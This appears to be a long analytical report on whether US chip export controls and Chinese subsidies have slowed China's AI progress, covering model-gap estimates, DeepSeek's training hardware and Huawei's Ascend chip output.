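| Epoch AI | Release dates of the closest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Trend lines for each country | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI | Forecast of when China matches Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well. For the other index, scaling01 had to estimate Kimi K3's score from early results. The last row is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will take to reach the level that Anthropic's Mythos Preview set in April, while the other rows show how long ago American developers reached the level Chinese developers are at now.

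Other assessments of Kimi K3 fit the longer estimates better. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had the model attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

A new DeepSeek model made headlines again in October. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China trailed by 3 per cent on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 out of 100 and the leading US model scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's lost 14 per cent more marks. The gap in scores has to shrink near the top of the scale, because the leader has little room left to improve.

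By late November, the concern had shifted to Chinese models falling behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the gap is six to seven months and projects that it could grow to nine because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Across the estimates given in months, the gap clearly narrowed after GPT-4 and has shown no obvious trend since.

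### The missing years before 2023

Epoch AI's series starts in January 2023, three months after the first rule, so it can't show whether Chinese developers were already catching up or falling behind before the controls. An event study would need to establish that first.

The late start of the shortage partly gets around this problem. If the controls did not constrain Chinese developers until 2024, then 2023 can serve as a "before" period, and the gap was wider then than it has been since. This suggests that the controls did not set Chinese developers back, but the comparison is weak because developers everywhere were also trying to catch up with GPT-4 in 2023.

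Estimates of training compute go back further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai, to August 2022, just before the first rule. GLM-130B has 130 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and its developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training also took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. This puts it about 27 months behind GPT-3. But the Chinese firm Inspur had trained a model on a similar scale in autumn 2021, which cuts the lag to about 16 months. The baseline is therefore unreliable, since it changes by almost a year depending on which Chinese model is used.

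In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with about fivefold elsewhere. The slower growth therefore began roughly a year before the October 2022 rule. Comparing the years before 2022 with the years after would make the controls appear responsible for a slowdown that had already started.

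Countries' shares of world supercomputer capacity are an even worse guide. China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500 around 2021, so secrecy partly explains its later decline in that ranking.

### Two explanations for a steady gap

A gap that stays at around seven months could mean that the controls had no effect and Chinese developers trail for other reasons, or that the controls kept them from catching up.

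The controls cannot have delayed Chinese developers by more than the gap between US and Chinese models, which averages seven months. This assumes that, without the controls, Chinese developers would at best have caught up with American developers, and that American developers would have moved as fast as they did.

The share of the gap caused by the controls depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, China has one fifth of the AI supercomputer performance of the United States. With compute growing 3-fold and efficiency improving 6-fold a year, the formula for capability delay gives ln(5)/ln(18) years, or 6.7 months, which is very close to the measured gap. If China would have had half as much compute as the United States without the controls, the gap would have been 2.9 months, and the controls would account for the other 3.8. The controls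 would account for none of the gap if American firms would have outspent Chinese firms five to one anyway.

The close match with the measured gap may well be luck. The 6.7-month estimate could be anywhere from 4 to 11 months under Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains, and the dataset covers only a small part of the world's compute. The formula also leaves out distillation. If Chinese developers learn from each new American model soon after its release, they could stay about the same number of months behind with quite different amounts of compute.

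Access to chips is not the only thing that determines model performance, since developers that faced no export ban have trailed DeepSeek. Meta could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, but Epoch AI scores its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, at 132.7, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek-R1, released three months earlier. The French developer Mistral scored 134.9 in May 2025, when DeepSeek's updated model scored 141.8. Neither company is a good proxy for how China would have done without controls.

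Better evidence would have to come from inside China. Records of training runs that developers shrank or postponed for lack of chips would show a delay directly. Researchers could also compare Chinese firms that stockpiled many chips or rented them abroad with similar firms that did neither. If the second group kept pace until 2024 and then fell behind, the controls would be the likely cause. Loosening the rules would provide another test, as long as nothing else changed at the same time, such as a crackdown on distillation.

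### Chris Miller's assessment

In a July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, saw no serious effect of the chip controls on Chinese models. He relied mainly on benchmarks, including a chart from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, on which Chinese developers looked like fast followers at worst.

Miller's argument uses two different standards. For chipmaking, he asked what China's largest chipmaker would have achieved with the machines it was not allowed to buy, and concluded that the controls had done great damage. For models, he compared Chinese developers with American ones and found them close. He did not ask what Alibaba or DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s, so the controls could have held Chinese developers back considerably even though the gap is small.

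Miller acknowledged that the gap might grow over the following year or two as American firms built far larger computing clusters. Sixteen months later, the estimates show no clear widening, which counts somewhat in his favour.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, puts much more weight on chips. She argues that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and that the supply of advanced chips and memory now limits China's computing power. She adds that the shortage has an indirect effect that compute calculations miss, because researchers are less willing to leave American companies for Chinese ones partly because they would have fewer chips for experiments. But lifting the controls would not remove other differences. The same passage lists Chinese salaries of roughly one eighth of the American level, and DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff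 at the end of 2025.

Miller and Qian disagree less about how the controls affected the use of AI than about how they affected its development. Miller thought the controls might have made it harder for Chinese firms to run their models for large numbers of users, and he found that the controls had kept Chinese AI hardware almost entirely out of foreign markets. The only overseas project he could name was a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted.

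## DeepSeek: a leading model trained on restricted chips

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer working under the chip controls, because it published detailed accounts of how it trained its models. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and owns it. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first controls. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned that many.

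### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip). Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of these, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

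This is the cost of renting chips for the final training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report acknowledges, and is far less than the company's hardware cost to buy. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, also estimated that they had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. Many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips with slow links, which is fairly strong evidence that it did train V3 on H800s, although it would have had good reason to hide any use of banned chips.

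In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained V3 on thousands of examples of readable step-by-step reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It then fine-tuned the model on selected answers and other text, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. CTV News reported that DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of training R1 in September 2025, in a *Nature* article that put it at $294,000 and said the training used 512 H800s. This was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

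V3 and R1 are therefore evidence about the October 2022 rule, which allowed sales of the H800, and much weaker evidence about the stricter rule of October 2023.

### Workarounds for slow links, and savings on any chip

DeepSeek's cluster consisted of servers with eight H800 chips each. Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and chips in different servers use a slower network called InfiniBand. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 900. DeepSeek gave each server eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost speed.

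DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations among several chips and needs very fast links. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over eight servers but sent each token to at most four of those servers, which limited traffic on the slow network. It also wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that lets chips calculate on one batch of data while exchanging data from another. Without this overlap, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

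| Method | Benefit | Response to the H800's slower links? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Less traffic over NVLink | Yes |
| Limiting each token to four servers | At most four trips over the network per token, instead of eight | Partly |
| DualPipe | Hides nearly all communication time | Partly |
| Mixture of experts | 250 billion operations per token in training, against 2,448 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model | No |
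| 8-bit arithmetic | Up to twice the speed of 16-bit arithmetic | No |
| Compressed attention memory | 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for the same Llama model | No |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Text generation 1.8 times as fast | No |

The two "partly" entries deal mostly with traffic between servers, which the H800's slower NVLink did not affect. H100s with the same network cards would have had the same bottleneck. DeepSeek also notes that DualPipe saves time even when chips exchange little data.

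The largest savings would have been useful on any hardware, and some of the ideas were several years old. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture of experts to a Google translation model from 2020 and notes that Mistral used it in Mixtral in January 2024. Neither company faced a chip ban. DeepSeek does seem to have been the first to show that 8-bit training works for a very large open model, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time.

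### Did scarcity speed DeepSeek up?

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI, because engineers with few chips have to use them efficiently, while American engineers with plenty feel less pressure to do so. Brookings noted that this argument assumes DeepSeek's cost claims are accurate.

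The argument depends on the assumption that, without the controls, DeepSeek would have had more chips and worse methods. The controls sped it up only if its methods improved enough to outweigh the loss of compute. Zhao and colleagues give a rough idea of that loss. Their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", which they do not specify. If American export controls were the reason, and DeepSeek would otherwise have filled the network, the controls kept it from installing about seven eighths of the cluster.

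To break even, scarcity would have had to make DeepSeek's methods eight times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency improves 6-fold a year, at which rate the whole field needs about 14 months for an eightfold gain. DeepSeek's responses to slow links cannot account for a gain of that size, because chips that spend half their time communicating can at most double their speed by hiding all of that communication. The remaining factor of four would have to come from methods such as mixture of experts, which other developers adopted without any shortage.

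The weaker claim that the controls changed what Chinese researchers worked on is more plausible. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less compute. The study presents this as an association. Like the increase in patents after the 2007 rule, the shift is compatible with either faster or slower progress overall.

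Even if scarcity did produce better methods, they could have sped up progress worldwide without China narrowing its gap with the United States. DeepSeek published its methods, and CSIS reports that American firms were soon adapting them for their own models.

### Would China be ahead without the controls?

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report on DeepSeek, has argued that without the controls China might already be ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that if the controls were lifted, tens of millions of leading Nvidia chips would flow into China, which would soon overtake the United States. The think tank IFP claimed only that Chinese firms would probably have developed powerful models much more quickly with full access to American chips.

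Allen attributes much of DeepSeek's success to a mistake in the October 2022 rule. US officials expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They did not know that Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing tiny electrical fuses, which allowed it to offer a legal version almost immediately. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not fix the rule until October 2023.

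Blocking the A800 and H800 from the start might not have prevented V3, however. High-Flyer already owned its 10,000 A100s, which together have about one and a half times the 16-bit speed of 2,048 H800s. The A100 cannot do the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for most of V3's training. Even if DeepSeek got the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic on its H800s, the A100s would on paper have needed only about 30 per cent longer, or 16 more days of pre-training. The actual delay would probably have been longer, because the model would have taken up more memory and more chips would have had to communicate. High-Flyer may also have needed some of the A100s for trading. Still, the mistake in the rule looks less decisive for V3 than Allen's account suggests.

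Whether China as a whole would be ahead without the controls depends on how many chips its firms would have bought and how well they would have used them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that about 790,000 A800s and H800s reached China before the 2023 ban. V3's final run used about 0.26% of that number. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all bought the chips, but DeepSeek became known as China's leading AI lab, so a large supply of chips wasn't enough to put a company in the lead, even within China.

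Few observations could refute Allen's claim, because it concerns what "might" have happened. The best test would be a period in which Chinese firms could buy as many leading chips as they wanted. If they still trailed by seven months after a couple of years, the claim would look wrong. WorldECR (2025) also reports a more precise prediction by Allen that even extremely aggressive controls would not give the United States a lead of more than a year or two. The measured gap of around seven months is consistent with this prediction, though a gap of three years would refute it.

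Liang Wenfeng's complaint that chip bans, not money, held DeepSeek back is easier to check because it concerns a single company. It implies that DeepSeek could have bought more chips and would have used them to build better models sooner, which its internal records could confirm or refute. The mostly empty network supports his claim. The 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis reported would count against it, though most were H20s, which are slow at training. CSIS mentions reports in early 2025 that DeepSeek was seeking venture capital, so money may have become a constraint too.

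### Were DeepSeek's savings unusual?

If scarcity made DeepSeek exceptionally efficient, its costs should have fallen faster than those of developers with unrestricted access to chips. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is one possible comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that year that training its foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million. Twenty-one months later, V3 outperformed GPT-4 for $5.6 million, at least 18 times less. If the compute needed for a fixed capability had fallen 3-fold a year, the rate CSIS takes from earlier Epoch AI work, the saving over that period would have been about 7-fold. The saving would have been 23-fold at the rate of 6-fold a year from Ho and colleagues. V3 therefore looks roughly in line with the trend, although Altman's figure may cover more than a final training run and chips had also become cheaper.

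V3 looks much more unusual when compared with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out only five months earlier. V3's training took about a tenth as many operations per token, whereas the expected saving over five months, at a rate of 6-fold a year, is about 2-fold. Much of the difference reflects Meta's choice of a dense design, which uses every parameter for every token, when mixture of experts was already available.

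The cost of running models was also falling quickly before V3. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, two months before V3's release. That is a fall of about 19-fold a year. CSIS therefore treats DeepSeek's efficiency as a continuation of the trend, and finds it more surprising that the advance came from a Chinese lab.

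The most useful comparison would be with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they do not publish how much compute they use to train their models. DeepSeek also has no track record from before October 2022, so nobody can check whether its engineers became more efficient after the controls. They may have been efficient from the start, since High-Flyer came from a business where firms spend heavily to save nanoseconds.

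### V4 and the switch to Huawei

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed R2, its planned successor to R1, after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. R2 had reportedly been due in May. DeepSeek kept improving V3 in the meantime, but it did not release its next major version, V4, until 24 April 2026, and then only as a preview. That was 16 months after V3, while V3 had come seven months after V2. If V4 replaced R2, it was about 11 months late, but the two may well have been separate projects. DeepSeek does not appear to have published a schedule, so this delay is much harder to measure than the delay to Tianhe-2.

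Even a confirmed delay would not be entirely due to American policy. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* mentions reports that China has pressed firms to use local chips, including through quotas. If DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips because Beijing wanted it to, China's own industrial policy caused part of the delay.

Many headlines called DeepSeek's V4 a Huawei model, which describes how it is run better than how it was trained. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports Huawei's claim that some of the training used its chips. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not disclosed whether export bans covered them.

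James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a Huawei-led team claimed in June 2026 to have post-trained V4 on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines a model after its main training run. For V3, it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2 per cent, so the claim is little evidence of whether Huawei's chips could handle the main run. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chips worked well for running models but still had trouble with training.

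There is also evidence that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of Chinese models. The researchers recovered traces of the numbers each model started with before training, then looked for the hardware that would produce them. Six models that four Chinese developers had released since April matched Blackwell, while the same companies' earlier models matched the previous generation, which includes the H100. The researchers reproduced the pattern for V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, on real Blackwell chips. The match shows which type of chip generated the starting numbers, and makes it likely, though not certain, that the same type did the training.

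If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwell chips, that weakens the case that efficient methods can replace advanced hardware, because a company that did not need the best American chips would have had little reason to obtain banned ones. The eight-month gap CAISI measured for V4 would also reflect controls that DeepSeek had partly evaded, and full enforcement might have made the gap larger.

Huawei's chips may face a harder test in 2027. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on the Ascend 950. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) traces the story to a Chinese financial newspaper that cited industry sources.

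## Chipmaking in China under equipment controls and state subsidy

DeepSeek's plan to train its next model on Huawei's chips depends on Huawei getting enough of them made. Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, a state-backed Chinese foundry (a factory that makes chips for other firms), to make its Ascend chips. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that calculate, with memory that feeds them data. American and allied export controls restrict China's access to the best machines for making the dies and to the best memory. The Chinese state subsidises domestic production of both.

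### How lithography limits the logic dies

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light, and ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In July 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC, according to a Reuters report cited by CSIS. SMIC therefore uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, both mass-produced chips this way before they switched to EUV. But each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect.

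Defects do the most damage to large dies. If a wafer has D fatal defects per square millimetre and each die has an area of A, the share of dies that work is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres, which at this defect rate would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. These yields look realistic, since Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC raised the yield of its Ascend line from 20 to 40 per cent within about a year.

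Older machines also limit the quality of each chip. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. Density can explain a factor of two at most, and the rest comes from die size, design and power. The lack of EUV machines therefore only partly explains why Huawei's chips are weaker, although low yields probably also pushed Huawei towards smaller dies.

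### Memory and the 2024 stockpile

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic dies. To generate text, a chip has to repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so slow memory leaves the logic dies idle. The 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte HBM stacks, and without them its finished logic dies are of little use for generating text.

Until the end of 2024, Huawei could get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. On 2 December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM, with full compliance required by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), describes the rule as covering everything more advanced than the HBM2E generation. Rhodium Group describes it as covering every generation then in production.

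The press had reported the plan six months earlier, and Chinese buyers stockpiled in the meantime. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement. Those 7 million are enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all types that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in 2025. The grace period probably postponed much of the rule's effect by about a year.

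Huawei also had a stock of foreign logic dies. It obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in breach of the export controls, so its output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make.

### Gaps in the equipment controls

The October 2022 rule covered chipmaking tools as well as chips, and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. American toolmakers immediately withdrew their service engineers from the affected factories. Japan and the Netherlands later tightened their own rules, but at the start of 2025 they still allowed their companies to service machines already installed in China, according to Rhodium Group. The December 2024 rule extended the American tool controls but left CXMT, China's leading memory maker, off the Entity List. CXMT had already stockpiled years' worth of tools.

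Other Chinese chipmakers also bought early. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive told investors that these chipmakers would probably soon buy less, because they were struggling to "digest" the machines they already had.

American toolmakers could also supply China from factories abroad. CSIS compared the three largest companies' equipment sales to China with exports of such equipment from the United States. In 2016 the two were nearly equal, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports. Bonnet and colleagues found that Singapore's equipment exports to China rose by 94 per cent after the controls, but Applied Materials and KLA, two of the three companies, have factories in Singapore. Some of the sales that American firms appear to have lost to foreign competitors may therefore be their own shipments from Singapore.

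### The Big Fund and other support

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, has bought shares in Chinese chip companies since 2014. Its third round, the $47.5 billion fund of May 2024, was almost as large as the first two combined and got its money from the central government and from state-owned banks and enterprises, according to Fortune (2024). That round included a $2 billion investment in CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues.

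Besides the Big Fund, state support includes tax breaks, free land and grants, according to CSIS, which reports that the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. Local governments also run their own funds, including one set up by the city of Beijing, the South China Morning Post reports. The central government has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to make companies buy Chinese chips, according to the Hindustan Times. This puts AI developers at a disadvantage, at least until the Chinese chips are as good.

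Some of the subsidy money was wasted. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* attributes the state's tighter control of the third funding round partly to fraud and corruption in earlier rounds and partly to US-led sanctions.

### Do Chinese subsidies make firms more productive?

The fullest evidence covers Chinese industry as a whole. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) covers non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. These companies must disclose direct subsidies, which rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year over the period. Branstetter and colleagues used a language model, checked by hand, to sort the payments by purpose, such as research, new equipment or employment.

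They then estimated each firm's total factor productivity, meaning how much it sells compared with what its inputs would predict. For each industry they fitted the equation

ln(sales) = α + β ln(workers) + γ ln(assets) + δ ln(materials) + ε,

where ε, the part of sales that the inputs do not explain, is the firm's productivity. Finally, they compared changes in productivity with the subsidies a firm had received over the latest three years, allowing for fixed differences between firms and for changes common to all firms in a year.

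Subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, whose relative productivity then declined further. Even subsidies for research or better equipment were not associated with faster productivity growth. Employment, however, rose in the year of the subsidy.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. If officials rescue firms that are already declining, subsidies will appear to cause the decline. Their method also puts chipmakers at a particular disadvantage, because a company that spends a subsidy on a new chip factory adds assets immediately but sales only years later, which lowers its measured productivity in the meantime. The data exclude share purchases like those of the Big Fund, and they omit Huawei because it is not a listed company. *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes the systematic study of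 Chinese industrial policy as still in its infancy.

*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Li and Branstetter, 2024) uses difference-in-differences to compare firms covered by the 2015 industrial plan, which includes semiconductors, with other firms. The covered firms received more innovation subsidies and spent a larger share of their revenue on research, but showed no clear gains in patents or productivity. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, the covered firms were already more productive than the others before the plan.

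The measured effect of subsidies depends on the study's method. Branstetter and colleagues describe two studies of one Chinese fund for small technology firms. The first matched recipients with similar firms and found that recipients had more patents and exports. The second used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no effect on patents or survival. The second design is usually more reliable, because firms just on either side of a cut-off differ very little. *Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance.

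Subsidies can speed up AI even if productivity is low, because developers need chips and a wasteful factory still produces some. Another study that Branstetter and colleagues cite found that Chinese shipbuilding subsidies led to large increases in output and world market share but little increase in profits or innovation. If the same happened with AI chips, China would be overpaying for compute but would have more of it. The productivity studies give strong reason to doubt that China gets value for money, but they are much weaker evidence against an increase in chip output.

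### Estimates of output in 2026

Huawei does not publish production figures, so analysts estimate them from the scarcest input, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI starts with the number of wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM each month, which SemiAnalysis expects to grow from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It then adjusts for the share of memory that works and for the five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's output, adds the output of a smaller supplier, and divides the total by the memory in each chip. Epoch AI estimates that this would yield about 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM in 2026.

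That estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Two that concern only timing, the five-month lag and treating the wafer figures as year-end rates, together reduce it fourfold.

Epoch AI then adds 430,000 Ascend 910Cs made with HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled in 2025, 80,000 newer chips with HBM smuggled in 2026, and 750,000 chips that use slower, ordinary memory. It bases its smuggling figures on unusual revenue at two memory distributors and describes them as highly speculative. This brings the total to about 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. An Ascend 950 does about half the work of an H100, so the 910Cs must account for roughly 340,000 of these H100 equivalents, and the 80,000 newer chips with smuggled HBM for about 40,000. On these estimates, about 43 per cent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 would depend on memory that it can no longer legally buy.

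The best-known rival estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), is that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, compared with 6.89 million for the United States (quoted in Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee). The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) deliberately made generous assumptions about Huawei's production in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

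| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share of the American total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million chips | 3.8% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia's |
| IFP, quoted by Feith | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 0.9–2.3% of US production |
| CFR, generous assumptions | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's |

The figures in the middle column look further apart than they are because they use different units. If one B300 equals 6.75 Ascend 950s, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips amount to about 220,000 B300s, not far above the top of IFP's range. Reports also confuse chips with dies. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report of up to 1.6 million dies, which would make only 800,000 chips with two dies each. The estimates of Huawei's output differ severalfold, but all of them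 put it at a few per cent of American output or less. The real gap is probably wider, because the estimates compare rated speeds and don't account for Huawei's worse software.

Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, close to Epoch AI's later figure. But they expected Huawei's total output to fall unless it got more foreign HBM, whereas Epoch AI now expects it to nearly double. Much of the difference comes from the 750,000 chips with ordinary memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei sells these chips mainly for processing users' prompts, which needs less memory speed than writing the answers.

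CXMT has since started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. The Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of these chips are usable. Raising that to two fifths would double the supply without more machines, so manufacturing experience could matter as much as new factories.

Analysts disagree more about SMIC. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculate that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies, so memory would run out first. The Hindustan Times describes SMIC's capacity as limited and slow to expand. Both could be right, since SMIC also makes phone chips, and logic dies would become the next bottleneck if the memory supply improved.

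Market share is a worse measure of Chinese chipmaking than output, because a ban on foreign chips would raise Chinese firms' share even if their factories made no more chips than before. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and the bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 per cent of that market in 2028.

### Two policies, one outcome

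The separate effects of export controls and subsidies can't be worked out from Huawei's output alone. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million AI chips. If Huawei would have made a million with neither policy, it could have reached that total because controls halved output and subsidies tripled it, or because controls cut output by a tenth and subsidies raised it by two thirds. Nobody knows how many chips Huawei would have made with neither policy.

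The timing of China's subsidies and the American controls does little to separate their effects, because each policy partly caused the other. CSIS points out that China's 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set the goals of making 30 per cent of some advanced chipmaking equipment at home by 2025 and producing EUV machines by 2030. The modern American controls began in April 2018, with a ban on selling chips to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The ban alarmed Chinese leaders, and the central government then told local governments to do everything in their power to support the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its supply chain, before any significant American control applied to the company. The United States responded in turn by putting memory companies linked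 to Huawei on the Entity List around the time of the December 2024 rule.

"The effect of the controls" can therefore mean how much they slow Chinese chipmaking if subsidies stay the same, or how much they slow it including the effect of the extra subsidies they provoke. The second slowdown will usually be smaller.

ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) argues that the controls ended up helping Huawei, which claims to have replaced more than 13,000 components by 2023. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also concludes that the controls clearly accelerated China's pursuit of self-reliance. A second CSIS paper distinguishes between wanting to replace foreign suppliers and managing to do so. It grants that the controls increased the desire, but finds that research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before the controls and somewhat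 more slowly after 2021. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers still supplied only about 10 to 15 per cent of the equipment bought in China.

### Comparisons with uncontrolled goods

China came to dominate solar cells and the machines for making them, although the United States never restricted exports of those machines. CSIS uses this to show that China does not need export controls to push it towards self-sufficiency. The example is good evidence for that narrow point, but it is little evidence of how much the chip controls slowed China, because solar equipment is far simpler than chipmaking equipment.

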